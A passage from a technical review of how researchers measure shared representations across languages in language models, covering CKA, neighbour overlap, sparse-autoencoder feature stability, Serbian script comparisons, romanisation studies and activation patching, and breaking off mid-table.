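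CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

A score of 1 means that the tables are identical apart from scale. CKA compares relations among English sentences with relations among French sentences. Because it never compares an English vector directly with a French one, it works even if the vectors come from different models.

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) applied CKA to the Goldfish models, small language models that each learned from a single language. The last layers' average score over 36 language pairs was 0.72 when every token in a sentence had equal weight. On the same models and sentences, the average was 0.78 when later tokens had more weight, and only 0.38 when the researchers compared corresponding words. Comparing CKA scores from different papers is therefore of little use unless both papers pooled tokens in the same way.

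Other measures consider only which sentences lie close together. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap finds each sentence's k nearest neighbours in English and, separately, the k nearest neighbours of its translation in French. It then averages the proportion that match:

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nₑₙ(i) ∩ N_fr(i)| / k

This score falls as the collection of sentences grows. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues showed this with pictures and captions instead of translations in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026). With k fixed at 10, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 examples to 0.008 among 15 million. In a small collection, the only other picture of a car may be a nearest neighbour in both models because nothing closer is available. A large collection contains many cars, and the two models mostly differ on which are most similar. For languages, a high overlap on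 a thousand assorted sentences could likewise mean only that the model groups sentences into the same broad topics in both languages.

Doshi and colleagues prefer information imbalance, which uses ranks. For each English sentence, they find its nearest neighbour in English, then rank the French sentences by distance from the original sentence's translation and record where the neighbour's translation falls. The average rank over n sentences, multiplied by 2/n, gives a score near 0 for very similar representations and about 1 for unrelated ones. If the average rank is 100 out of 2,000, for instance, the score is 0.1.

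### Similar maps with different directions

If one of two prints of the same city map is rotated by 90 degrees, the distances between landmarks and each landmark's neighbours remain the same on both. But the instruction "go towards the top of the page" leads to different places.

A model's vectors for two languages can differ by a rotation. Suppose the vectors have only two entries, and the English words are "small" at (3, 0), "large" at (−3, 0), "hot" at (0, 1) and "cold" at (0, −1). The French words are rotated a quarter-turn, with "petit" at (0, 3), "grand" at (0, −3), "chaud" at (−1, 0) and "froid" at (1, 0). CKA would be 1, because rotation doesn't change it. But a probe trained on the English words for size would learn that a positive first entry means "small". It could not distinguish "petit" from "grand", since both have 0 there, and it would classify "froid" as small.

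Doshi and colleagues distinguish similarity from alignment. Two sets of representations have geometric similarity if they have the same pattern of distances, even if the directions differ. They have coordinate alignment if they encode the same information along the same directions, so that a readout fitted on one language works on the other. Many papers use "alignment" for both, including papers that measure only CKA.

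| Measure | Result for the rotated words | What a high score supports |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 1 | Geometric similarity overall |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | 1 | Geometric similarity at short range |
| Jaccard similarity of active features | 0 for "small" and "petit" | Coordinate alignment |
| English probe tested on French | No better than guessing on size | Coordinate alignment for one property |

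CKA cannot establish that a feature is active in several languages, because an SAE feature is a direction and CKA does not test whether two sets of representations use the same directions. Zhou and colleagues found high CKA scores between English and French models that had no parameters, vocabulary or training text in common, even though a feature of one model is not defined in the other.

Zhou and colleagues found that a single rotation, fitted on parallel sentences, was enough to map one Goldfish model's vectors onto another's, which means the two sets of vectors have a similar shape. The standard method for fitting the rotation is orthogonal Procrustes, which finds the matrix W that minimises ‖XW − Y‖ subject to WᵀW = I, where each row of X is a vector from one model and the same row of Y is its counterpart from the other. *Double Trouble* (2026) explains that such a transformation makes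 two coordinate systems comparable without changing distances or angles within either. That paper fits the rotation on one set of words and measures disagreement on others, which is a sensible precaution because a flexible enough fit can make almost any two small sets of points coincide.

Two languages can also have geometrically similar representations within a single model even when a probe fitted on one does not work on the other. Doshi and colleagues found this in small transformers trained on pairs of artificial languages when no training sentence mixed the two.

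Testing a probe in a second language is the most direct check on coordinate alignment, but the results can mislead. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) reports a test of the multilingual model XGLM-1.7B in seventeen languages, in which a probe had to distinguish sentences with correct subject–verb agreement from sentences with errors. Across all 272 ordered pairs of languages, accuracy fell as the languages became less alike in type (r = −0.66). But in four of the languages, the probe did no better than chance even in the language it was trained on. When such a probe fails in a second language, the failure is not evidence about what the languages share, because the probe had learned nothing that could transfer.

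A probe may also fail because one language's vectors are shifted relative to the other's. If the French map were the right way up but shifted five units to the right, "petit" would be at (8, 0) and "grand" at (2, 0). The direction for size would be the same as in English, but both words would count as small under the rule "positive means small". Subtracting each language's average vector would fix this. CKA does this automatically, which is another reason a high CKA score doesn't guarantee that an English probe will work unchanged.

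CKA still helps predict how well a model transfers from one language to another. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) reports that CKA correlated with transfer more strongly than measures of how similar the languages are, though the strength of the correlation varied by task and model. Perhaps geometric similarity and coordinate alignment tend to increase together in multilingual models, which would make a measure of one a reasonable indicator of the other.

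### How much overlap to expect from unrelated sentences

All of these scores need a baseline, because unrelated sentences don't score zero. In the earlier example of two sentences with 20 active features each, eight of the 11 shared features might be active on almost any text, for instance because they respond to full stops or formal prose. An unrelated pair would share those eight and have a similarity of 8/32, or 0.25. Only the difference between 0.25 and the translated pair's 0.38 would reflect the translation.

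CKA also has a high baseline, in its case because the vectors are long relative to the number of sentences. For unrelated random vectors with d entries, spread evenly in all directions, the expected score on n sentences is about d/(n + d). With the 4,096 entries of Llama 3.1 8B and 1,000 sentences, that is 0.80. Real activations vary mainly along a limited number of directions, so the inflation is usually smaller, though still present. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that it grows with the ratio of vector length to sample size, so models can appear more similar merely because their vectors are longer. Neighbour overlap with k neighbours has a chance level of k/(n − 1), which is less than 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 sentences.

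The usual remedy is to keep the English sentences in order, randomly reorder the French ones, and compute the score again. The sentences are the same but are no longer paired with their translations, so any similarity that remains can't come from translation. Gröger and colleagues repeat this many times to see how high the score gets by chance. If a study reports only the best-matching pair of layers, they also pick the best pair in each shuffle, because the maximum of a thousand comparisons will be high even when nothing is related. When they applied this correction to vision and language models, most of the apparent convergence in CKA disappeared, but the agreement between nearest neighbours remained.

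A shuffled baseline can change how language pairs compare. In the middle layers of the Goldfish models, English scored about the same with Uzbek (0.80) as with Amharic (0.81), but with shuffled sentences the scores were 0.25 and 0.41. Relative to the baseline, English had noticeably less in common with Amharic than with Uzbek. Zhou and colleagues shuffled once for each pair of languages, which is enough to show that the gaps between real and shuffled scores are large, but not how much the baseline varies between shuffles.

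### Shared concepts in English and Mandarin

Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, applied the same logic to concepts, which they define as clusters of similar activations instead of directions. A cluster can follow a curved region of the space that no single direction would capture. They first found clusters in each layer using English and Mandarin text from Wikipedia. Then they ran 5,000 translation pairs through the models and calculated what share of each sentence's activity fell into each cluster. If 30% of an English sentence's activity is in some cluster and 10% of its translation's is, that cluster contributes 10% to what they call shared mass:

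shared mass = Σ꜀ min(pₑₙ,꜀, p_zh,꜀)

For a baseline, they shuffled the Mandarin sentences 200 times in each layer. The table gives averages over all layers.

| Model | Translation pairs | Shuffled pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.141 | 0.140 | 0.001 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.176 | 0.152 | 0.024 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.245 | 0.196 | 0.049 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.244 | 0.201 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.039 |

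Most of the shared mass does not depend on the sentences being translations of each other. GPT-2, which learned almost entirely from English, shares 14% between English and Mandarin whether or not the sentences match. The largest Qwen model shares the most on translation pairs, but it shares less than the smallest once the baseline for unmatched sentences is subtracted. This is some evidence that sharing does not always grow with scale, although the three Qwen models differ by only a hundredth.

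Averaging over layers understates how strong the effect is at its peak. The difference peaked at 0.098 in Llama, four times the average, and at 0.119 in Qwen3-4B. The peaks were in early layers (layer 2 in Llama and layer 10 of 64 in Qwen3-32B), not in the middle layers, where most work finds the greatest similarity. Specht and colleagues used a different unit, language pair and set of models, so it is hard to say which of these explains the discrepancy.

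Specht and colleagues then asked a language model to label the shared clusters as semantic, syntactic or mixed. Semantic clusters accounted for a prominent part of the difference in early layers, but much of that difference remained unlabelled. The two larger Qwen models also had a peak in syntactic sharing within their first four layers. They suggest punctuation and sentence structure as possible explanations.

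Shuffled baselines account for surface properties that all the sentences have in common, such as a full stop, but not for those that a sentence shares only with its own translation. A question and its translation both end in a question mark, while a randomly chosen partner usually doesn't. A sentence and its translation are also more likely to share numbers, names and a similar length. Zhou and colleagues' claim that surface token statistics can't explain the gap between their matched and shuffled sentences therefore seems too strong. A stricter baseline would pair each question with another question of similar length on the same topic. People write Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, so a comparison can change the script while keeping the words the same.

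### Whether SAE features are stable enough to count

A count of shared features also assumes that the features are the right units to count. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAEs find a unique and complete set of indivisible features. They inserted features from larger SAEs into smaller ones trained on the same activations. Some insertions reduced the reconstruction error, so the smaller SAEs had been missing information. They also trained another SAE on the feature directions, which split a feature for Einstein into components for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They concluded that researchers should choose an SAE size to suit the task, since larger SAEs both add new features and merge old ones.

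This choice affects comparisons of languages. Suppose a larger dictionary replaces three of the 11 shared features in the earlier example with separate English and French versions. The two sentences then share eight features out of 32, and the Jaccard similarity drops from 0.38 to 0.25, although the model has not changed.

Retraining an SAE on the same activations from a different random start also changes its features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) measured this by matching the features of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible. A feature counted as shared if it and its partner pointed in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 on both the input and output side). Two SAEs for the small model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, and two larger ones for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Many of the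 unmatched features were interpretable, so each SAE lacked some meaningful features that another had. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

In a later study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) got more encouraging results. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that an average feature reappeared in about three quarters of them. Their SAEs were smaller than the ones for Llama, and the researchers required features to match only on the output side, which probably explains much of the difference. The features that almost never reappeared contributed little to reconstruction or to the model's predictions. They also tended to concern surface form, with 39% of their automatic descriptions mentioning substrings, compared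 with 11% for stable features. Although the individual unstable features varied between SAEs, together they spanned much the same region of the space each time.

This suggests that features for meanings are more reproducible than the raw figure of 30% implies, and that counting only stable features would be more informative. But GPT-2 is essentially an English model, so the result doesn't show that features shared across languages are among the stable ones. Researchers could check this by training several SAEs on a multilingual model and reporting how much the measured overlap between languages varies from one SAE to another.

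A good description of a feature isn't enough to show that the model learned it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. In many settings, automatic descriptions of these features scored about as well as descriptions of features from the trained models. But the features from the random models were simpler. They usually responded to only one or a few tokens and, unlike the trained models' features, didn't become more abstract in later layers.

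A language-agnostic feature that is active on both "small" and "小" is unlikely to be an artefact that would also appear in a model with random weights, because nothing in such a model links the two words. Digits, names and punctuation marks that occur in both languages would still produce some overlap in a random model. That overlap would be a useful baseline for how much identical tokens contribute by themselves.

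Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the model. They first trained SAEs on synthetic data with 3,200 known features. On a realistic version of these data, three out of four types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of the features, though they explained 71% of the variance. They then compared ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with ones whose feature directions were kept close to their random starting points. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones. They did about as well (0.73 against 0.72) on a test of causal editing, in which researchers try to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing, for example, the language it attributes to Parisians.

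The restriction still left the directions some room to adapt, and SAEs with completely random directions did worse at editing, scoring 0.57 to 0.62. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a critique of how the field evaluates SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. Still, finding a plausible shared feature and editing the model with it does not show that the feature is one of the model's own units.

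Defenders of SAEs can reply that a causal test doesn't need such units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, run the model, then remove one feature from the reconstruction and run it again. Both runs contain the same reconstruction error, so any difference in the output is due to the feature. If removing a feature impairs a model's answers about size in both English and French, the model was relying on something along the feature's direction in both languages, even if another SAE would have divided up the space differently.

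The reply seems right, but a feature's causal effect in one context is a poor predictor of its effect in another. Hoang and colleagues removed the same features from Gemma 2 2B in many contexts, and the changes in the output rarely lay along a single direction. We should expect some variation from a language-agnostic feature, because removing smallness from a question about opposites should make different tokens less likely in each language, "big" in English and "grand" in French. A causal test across languages therefore has to compare what the changes mean, and researchers must work out the right answer in each language beforehand.

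## Separating meaning from script, vocabulary and topic

Researchers have to vary script, vocabulary and topic one at a time to find out how much each contributes to the overlap between a sentence and its translation. An ordinary translation from English to Russian, for example, changes the alphabet, the words and the grammar together, so a low overlap could have several causes.

Serbian allows a cleaner comparison because it is written in two alphabets, and a fixed table converts spellings from one to the other. The word for "small" is "mali" in Latin letters and "мали" in Cyrillic. Only the letters differ, but a tokenizer gives the two spellings different tokens.

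### One sentence in two scripts

Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, assembled 30 sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. Each sentence came in English, Serbian Latin and Serbian Cyrillic. Karne ran them through five of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and recorded which SAE features were active at the last token of each sentence. The table gives the average Jaccard similarity across all models and layers tested.

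| Pair of texts | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|
| Same Serbian sentence, different scripts | 0.58 |
| Serbian sentence and its paraphrase, same script | 0.54 |
| Serbian sentence and its paraphrase, different scripts | 0.47 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences, different scripts | 0.28 |
| Unrelated Serbian and English sentences | 0.19 |

A model might have learned to link the two versions of a sentence from websites that publish every page in both scripts. Karne responds by citing the figure of 0.47, since a sentence in one script and its paraphrase in the other seldom appear together in training text. This is a good argument that the model did not simply memorise matching sentences, but a weaker one that it did not memorise matching words, because it will have met most common words in both scripts many times.

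The averages also combine models with opposite results. In the 270M model, overlap was 0.50 after a change of script and about 0.61 after paraphrasing within a script. In the 27B model, the figures were 0.65 and 0.50. Karne's conclusion that features are more sensitive to word choice than to script therefore fits the larger models but not the smallest. Between the 270M and 27B models, the overlap between unrelated sentences in different scripts fell from 0.42 to 0.21, so the gap between matching and unrelated sentences grew from 0.08 to 0.44. Specht and colleagues found no such growth between English and Mandarin in their three Qwen models.

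Karne's second study, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, has ten times as many sentences and a factorial design, which means that it varies several properties separately. The 300 sentences come from FLORES+, a public collection of professional translations, and cover news, travel and general knowledge. Karne used English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the paraphrases, and native speakers corrected those that changed the meaning or sounded unnatural, including 29% of the Serbian ones. These are the averages over all layers of Gemma 3 27B:

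| Pair of texts | What differs | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | Script | 0.73 |
| English sentence and English paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian Cyrillic and Russian | Language | 0.50 |
| English sentence and Russian paraphrase | Script, language and wording | 0.39 |
| English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | All of these and meaning | 0.13 |

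If each text activates 20 features, a similarity of 0.73 means that two texts share about 17. At 0.39 they share about 11, and at 0.13 they share fewer than five. The overlap between English sentences and Russian paraphrases peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers and then declined. The overlap between the two Serbian scripts stayed high into later layers and dropped sharply only near the output, where the model has to produce particular letters.

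The comparison between English and Russian is the most informative. "Mali" and "мали" correspond letter for letter, so a feature active on both might represent a spelling or a pronunciation. Few English words correspond to Russian ones in that way. Karne's paraphrases also put foreign names into Cyrillic, so the English and Russian texts share little besides digits and punctuation. Serbian and Russian are close relatives with many similar words, so the figure for that pair probably overstates what two unrelated languages in one script would share.

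The ranking of these results is more reliable than the exact scores. Overlap was lower throughout when Karne used SAEs with sixteen times as many features, and in Llama 3.1 8B the two Serbian scripts scored 0.48 instead of 0.73, but the general pattern held in both cases. The rise from 0.58 in the first study to 0.73 in the second also means little, since the second used smaller SAEs and one large model. Token count is a possible confounder, because the same sentence averages 45 tokens in Serbian Cyrillic and 40 in Serbian Latin, but this difference explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap.

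### Romanised text and units selected for language

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They used software to romanise text (respell it in Latin letters) in languages such as Hindi and Chinese, then identified the neurons and SAE features associated with each language in its usual script and in romanised form. The two sets overlapped little, with a Jaccard similarity typically below 0.3. In Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap for neurons rose to about 0.3 in the middle layers, while the overlap for SAE features stayed low throughout. The overlap between romanised text and English was close to zero.

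The two groups of results are compatible, mainly because Verma and colleagues compared only units that they had selected for their association with a language. For each unit, they estimated how often it is active in each language and calculated an entropy:

H = −Σ_L q_L log q_L

Here q_L is the unit's probability of being active on text in language L, divided by the sum of those probabilities over all languages. Entropy is 0 for a unit that is active in only one language and reaches its maximum, log 10, for a unit that is equally active in ten languages. Verma and colleagues kept units with low entropy and a dominant language. Language-agnostic features have high entropy, so this procedure discards them before the comparison begins.

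Suppose a Serbian sentence activates 20 features when written in Latin script and 20 when written in Cyrillic, and 17 of these are the same. The Jaccard similarity is 17/23, or 0.74. Suppose also that the other three features in each set respond to the letters of that script, and that the selection procedure picks only these six. The similarity among the selected features is then 0/6, or 0, although the model is the same and both figures are correct.

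Selection of this kind probably leaves out most features. *Inside Tiny Aya*, a report on a Cohere model for more than 70 languages, classifies about 76% of the 16,384 features in one layer as universal, 6% as specific to a script and 1.4% as specific to a language. These percentages count features without weighting them by their importance to the model. The report also found that an average token activates about 645 features in Irish but only 90 in Gujarati. That difference alone limits the Jaccard similarity of two such tokens to 0.14. Comparing two scripts of one language is less affected by this problem than comparing distant languages.

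Spelling may matter as well. Serbian speakers use both alphabets, though Latin seems to dominate online. Software that romanises Hindi produces spellings that people rarely type, so it makes the text unusual as well as changing its script. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* offers this as the reason for the contrast. Romanisation can also remove information. Without tone marks, the Chinese words for "mother", "horse" and "scold" all become "ma".

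Verma and colleagues reply that larger models translate romanised text well and still separate the two scripts, so poor comprehension doesn't fully explain the separation. That seems right, but a model can understand unusual spelling and still have features that respond to it. The selection procedure therefore looks like the more important difference. Researchers could test this by applying the procedure to the two Serbian scripts and by counting all active features on romanised Hindi.

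Verma and colleagues also shuffled the words within sentences, which destroys most of the grammar but keeps the letters and vocabulary. For many languages, most of the associated units stayed the same, with overlaps often above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Japanese. Units that survive shuffling but not respelling plausibly detect letters and common words. The finding is best read as a result about how models recognise a language. Many features that seem to represent Hindi actually represent Devanagari, the script usually used to write it.

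Some features may respond to Serbian in either alphabet. In Karne's first study, feature overlap was higher between unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts (0.28) than between unrelated Serbian and English sentences (0.19).

Intervention experiments also suggest that content and script are partly separate. *RomanLens* (2025) reports activation patching experiments in which models encoded concepts similarly in native and romanised scripts. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) averaged the activations of Llama 3.1 8B on Hindi and Arabic sentences in native script and on the same sentences in Latin letters. Adding the difference between the averages at every layer usually switched the script of the model's answer while largely preserving its meaning. For instance, the model answered a question in Devanagari about managing time with sensible advice in romanised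 Hindi.

Gurgurov and colleagues achieved much the same effect by patching only five attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention block. When they replaced these heads' activations with ones from native-script text at every step, the model answered all 70 romanised Hindi prompts in Devanagari. Patching only the first generated token worked on 36%. Patching heads they had identified using Hindi and Arabic also switched the script in most of five other languages, including Russian and Greek. So these heads seem to control script largely independently of language. Switching to Latin letters was less reliable, and the relevant activity was spread over many more heads.

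Another result from the same work complicates the idea that a model's middle layers are independent of script. Gurgurov and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies a model's last step to an earlier layer to see which token it would predict from there. When Llama 2 13B respelled the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari, pieces of its romanised spelling, "ka", "adu" and "va", appeared in the later layers before the Devanagari characters did. The representation that two scripts share inside a model may therefore sometimes be a Latin spelling. This happened more often in respelling than other researchers had observed in translation, which makes sense because respelling depends on a word's sounds and hardly on its meaning.

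### The full stop at the end

Both of Karne's studies record features only at the last token. In most sentences that token is probably a full stop, which is the same in Latin and Cyrillic text. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* prints 20 complete English sentences as examples, of which 19 end in a full stop and one in a quotation mark. Karne states that the two Serbian scripts share no tokens, which is true of words but not of the punctuation at which the studies probably take most of their measurements.

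Unrelated sentences usually end in full stops too, so the difference between 0.39 and 0.13 can't come from the full stop, except in the few cases where a question is paired with an unrelated statement.

The vector at a full stop contains information from the whole sentence. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, studied sentences such as "the actor will see the chef." in three recent models, Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B. Simple probes identified the subject, verb and object with high accuracy from the last layer's vector at the full stop. There were 77 possible occupations, so guessing could not have produced this accuracy.

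However, the position at which overlap is measured affects what it means. A feature that responds to Cyrillic letters would be active on the Cyrillic words but might be inactive at the full stop. Measuring at the full stop therefore probably understates the effect of a change of script across the whole sentence. It also favours information that helps predict the next sentence, such as the text's topic.

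In the second study, Karne compared other ways of reading the features. Averaging over all tokens gave the same order of effects, but the results varied erratically from layer to layer. Taking each feature's maximum pushed every similarity close to 1. Only the last token cleanly separated matching texts from unrelated ones. That is a practical reason for using it, but it also means that the clearest result depends on this choice. A useful check would be to delete the final punctuation and repeat the measurement on the last word, where the tokens differ.

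### Same topic, different meaning

Unrelated sentences are an easy baseline to beat. Karne matched the random partners for language, script and length, but not for topic, so a FLORES+ sentence about suspected bird flu in Croatia and Denmark could be paired with one about castles in the Loire Valley. A feature for disease would be active on the bird flu sentence and its Russian paraphrase, but not on the castle sentence. It would therefore raise the overlap between the first two without representing any of their claims about bird flu.

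The features that Karne shows make it a serious possibility that features shared across languages track topic rather than meaning. Several of those active in both English and Russian have automatic labels that name broad subjects, such as "Olympic athletes", "tourism", "diseases and conditions" and "musical instruments".

*Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. A topic model is a statistical model that describes each document as a mixture of a few themes. Girrbach and Akata define a topic model for vectors and show that finding the most probable themes behind the data leads to the SAE training objective. They conclude that SAE features are thematic components rather than directions for steering. The derivation shows that an SAE can be understood this way, but not that every feature is as broad as a topic. Successful steering,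 as with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, suggests that some features also affect what a model writes.

Topic also can't account for all of Karne's results. A paraphrase has the same topic as the original, so if features tracked only topic, paraphrasing would hardly reduce their overlap. In the 27B model of the first study, paraphrasing reduced the overlap to about 0.50, well below the 0.65 after a change of script. The features must be sensitive to something finer than topic, which could equally be vocabulary, sentence structure or meaning.

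A harder test would keep the topic and change what the sentence says. In Karne's study, the native speakers who checked the paraphrases were told to reject any that flipped a negation, changed a number or swapped the subject and object. One worked example contrasted a committee voting to approve a budget with one voting to reject it. The same changes would make a good baseline. Researchers would compare an English sentence with a Russian paraphrase and with a version of that paraphrase containing one of these changes. If the overlap were 0.39 for the first and 0.38 for the second, the features would barely reflect whether the committee approved the budget.

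Such a result would need careful interpretation, because both committee sentences are about a committee, a budget, a vote and a Tuesday. Even a model that represents concepts well should activate mostly the same features on both. The important question is whether some feature reliably distinguishes approving from rejecting in both English and Russian. Swapping subject and object is a harder test, because "The lawyer saved the author" and "the author saved the lawyer" involve the same concepts and differ only in their arrangement.

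Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, ran this last test within English. They compared each of 94 sentences like the one about the lawyer with a version that swapped the roles, and with a passive version that kept them ("the author was saved by the lawyer"). They measured the similarity of the vectors at the full stop in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B. The vectors were similar when the grammar was similar, whether or not the roles had been swapped, whereas people's judgements of similarity depended on the roles. The researchers found little sign of the roles in any subset of the vectors' entries, but some attention heads tracked the roles in both active and passive sentences.

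This is the closest available evidence on what an overlap at the full stop can miss, and it supports the objection. Two sentences can be highly similar at that position even if they reverse who saved whom. However, the evidence concerns whole vectors in older models, and a large common component can hide a small difference that the model still uses.

Zhang and McCoy describe how a vector could store the arrangement as well as the concepts. If a model simply added a vector for each concept, the two sentences about the lawyer would produce the same sum. In a tensor product representation, each concept is first combined with its role. For "the actor will see the chef", the vector at the full stop is approximately

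h ≈ W vec(f_actor ⊗ r_subject + f_see ⊗ r_verb + f_chef ⊗ r_object) + b

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, which gives a table of numbers. "Vec" writes that table as one long list, and W and b fit the list to the model's vector. Swapping the actor and the chef changes the table, so the sum now differs. The formula explained more than 60% of the variance in the three language models.

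These results don't contradict those of Denning and colleagues. All of Zhang and McCoy's sentences are active, so the subject is always both the first noun and the one who acts. A probe that identifies the subject could be detecting its position, its grammatical function or its role in the event. Denning and colleagues use passive sentences to separate these, and the evidence for roles is weaker in those sentences.

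Neither study compares languages, but Serbian would also be useful here. It marks the object with an ending, so "Advokat je spasao autora" and "Autora je spasao advokat" both mean that the lawyer saved the author, although the nouns change places. A feature that tracked the rescuer in both Serbian word orders and in English would represent more than a topic or a list of words.

### Formulas, code and drawings

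Another way to remove surface cues is to express concepts in forms other than ordinary language. In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) expressed each of 18 reasoning concepts, such as finding a greatest common divisor, in English, Chinese, French, Python code, mathematical notation and a structured list of steps. They made three examples of each and ran them through five models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama 3.1 8B.

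The form of a text affected its vector much more than the concept did. Yuan and Su measured the distance between every pair of vectors and correlated it with whether the two texts had the same form, and separately with whether they had the same concept. The correlations peaked at 0.43 to 0.53 for form and 0.10 to 0.20 for concept. Yet probes trained to recognise the concepts in one form identified them in another 33–60% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. A small common component can therefore be enough to recognise a concept across forms, even when overall similarity is low.

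To isolate this component, Yuan and Su averaged each concept's vectors over all six forms and found the ten directions in which the averages differed most. Probes restricted to those directions did better, at 53–72%. When the researchers used only half of the concepts to find the directions, probes could still recognise the other half, though less well (33% in Llama 3.1 8B).

Yuan and Su overstate how equivalent their versions of a concept are. For the logical rule modus ponens, the English text reasons from rain to wet ground, and the formula mentions neither, which usefully removes the topic. But the Python version is a function called "modus_ponens", so it contains the name of the concept, which is the kind of surface cue that the experiment should exclude. The function also defines a rule without asserting that its condition holds.

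The causal evidence is weaker than it first appears. Replacing the ten-direction component of one text with the component from the same concept in another form preserved 90–96% of the model's ten most likely next tokens, whereas replacing the whole vector preserved only 44–56%. But replacing ten random directions preserved about 99%. Because both texts express the same concept, the test succeeds when the output barely changes, which would also happen if the directions hardly mattered. Removing the ten directions did alter the output, so they have some effect, but considerably less than the directions that distinguish the forms. A more convincing test would insert a different concept and check that the model's conclusion changes to match.

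Replacing whole vectors did reveal a large difference between forms. Going from English to mathematics preserved 65–73% of the likely next tokens, while going from English to code preserved 16–22%. Yuan and Su suggest that this is because prose and mathematics both state facts, whereas code gives a procedure. This is plausible, but code also has different next tokens, such as line breaks and indentation. Going from English to Chinese also preserved only 27–50%. The measure therefore mixes differences in reasoning with differences in what the model is about to write.

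Even a change in a question's format may alter the representation that a model uses. A function vector, built from the outputs of attention heads, makes a model perform a task it would otherwise infer from examples in the prompt. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice versions of tasks about the same concept, and found that the vectors from the two formats were nearly at right angles. They also found other vectors, called concept vectors, that were more stable across formats. So the most stable representation of a concept need not be the one that most affects the answer.

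Claude 3.5 Haiku has an eye feature that responds alike to eyes in prose, in faces made from keyboard characters and in drawing code. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, tested what activates it, after removing all comments that might have identified a picture. An @ sign activated the feature only after a few characters had outlined the top of a head. A small circle in the code activated it only if the outline of the face came first, and the feature stopped activating when the researchers moved the eyes above the outline. Changing the colour or size of the shapes made little difference.

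These drawings provide the contrast that Karne's random sentences lack, because the topic stays fixed. Eyes, noses and mouths all belong to one face, and in a drawing of a dog, the feature for each was most active at the right place. The features' errors were also understandable. After Tarng and colleagues moved the dog's mouth to another part of the code, the mouth feature was most active on the dog's red collar, a rounded rectangle that could be mistaken for a mouth.

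Features found in prose could also change drawings. Tarng and colleagues looked for a feature related to smiling in ordinary sentences, then steered against it while the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 drew a face in code. The smile became a frown, or a straight line when they steered at half strength. Shared spelling and vocabulary are poor explanations, since the code contains only coordinates and colours. The researchers describe the work as preliminary and show a handful of concrete objects. They also found that features that promote a word, such as "say smile", were better for steering than features that respond to the thing itself. The eye feature that recognises many forms and the smile feature that redraws a face are therefore different kinds of feature, in different models, and nobody has yet shown that one feature can be used for both recognition and drawing equally well.

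## Testing whether the model uses the shared representation

Researchers also test whether a model uses a shared feature by changing the activations and checking how the output changes, since measurements of overlap don't show this. The antonym experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku did this for a single relation. With word translation, researchers can run the same kind of test on hundreds of words, because a dictionary gives the right answer in every language.

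### Patching a word from one translation into another

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, in *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024). Each prompt contains five example translations, such as English "computer" with French "ordinateur". The last line gives a new word, such as "cloud", and stops at the opening quotation mark of its translation, so the next token should begin "nuage". The researchers scored an answer by adding up the probabilities of the first tokens of all the word's translations listed in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary.

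Their first experiment used two prompts at a time. One asked for a translation from German to Italian, say of the word for "book", and the other for a translation from French to Chinese, say of the word for "lemon". They copied the vector at the final quotation mark of the German–Italian prompt into the same position of the French–Chinese prompt, at one layer, and let the model continue from there. The outcome depended on the layer:

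| Layer of the copied vector | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "柠檬", Chinese for "lemon" |
| 12–16 | "limone", Italian for "lemon" |
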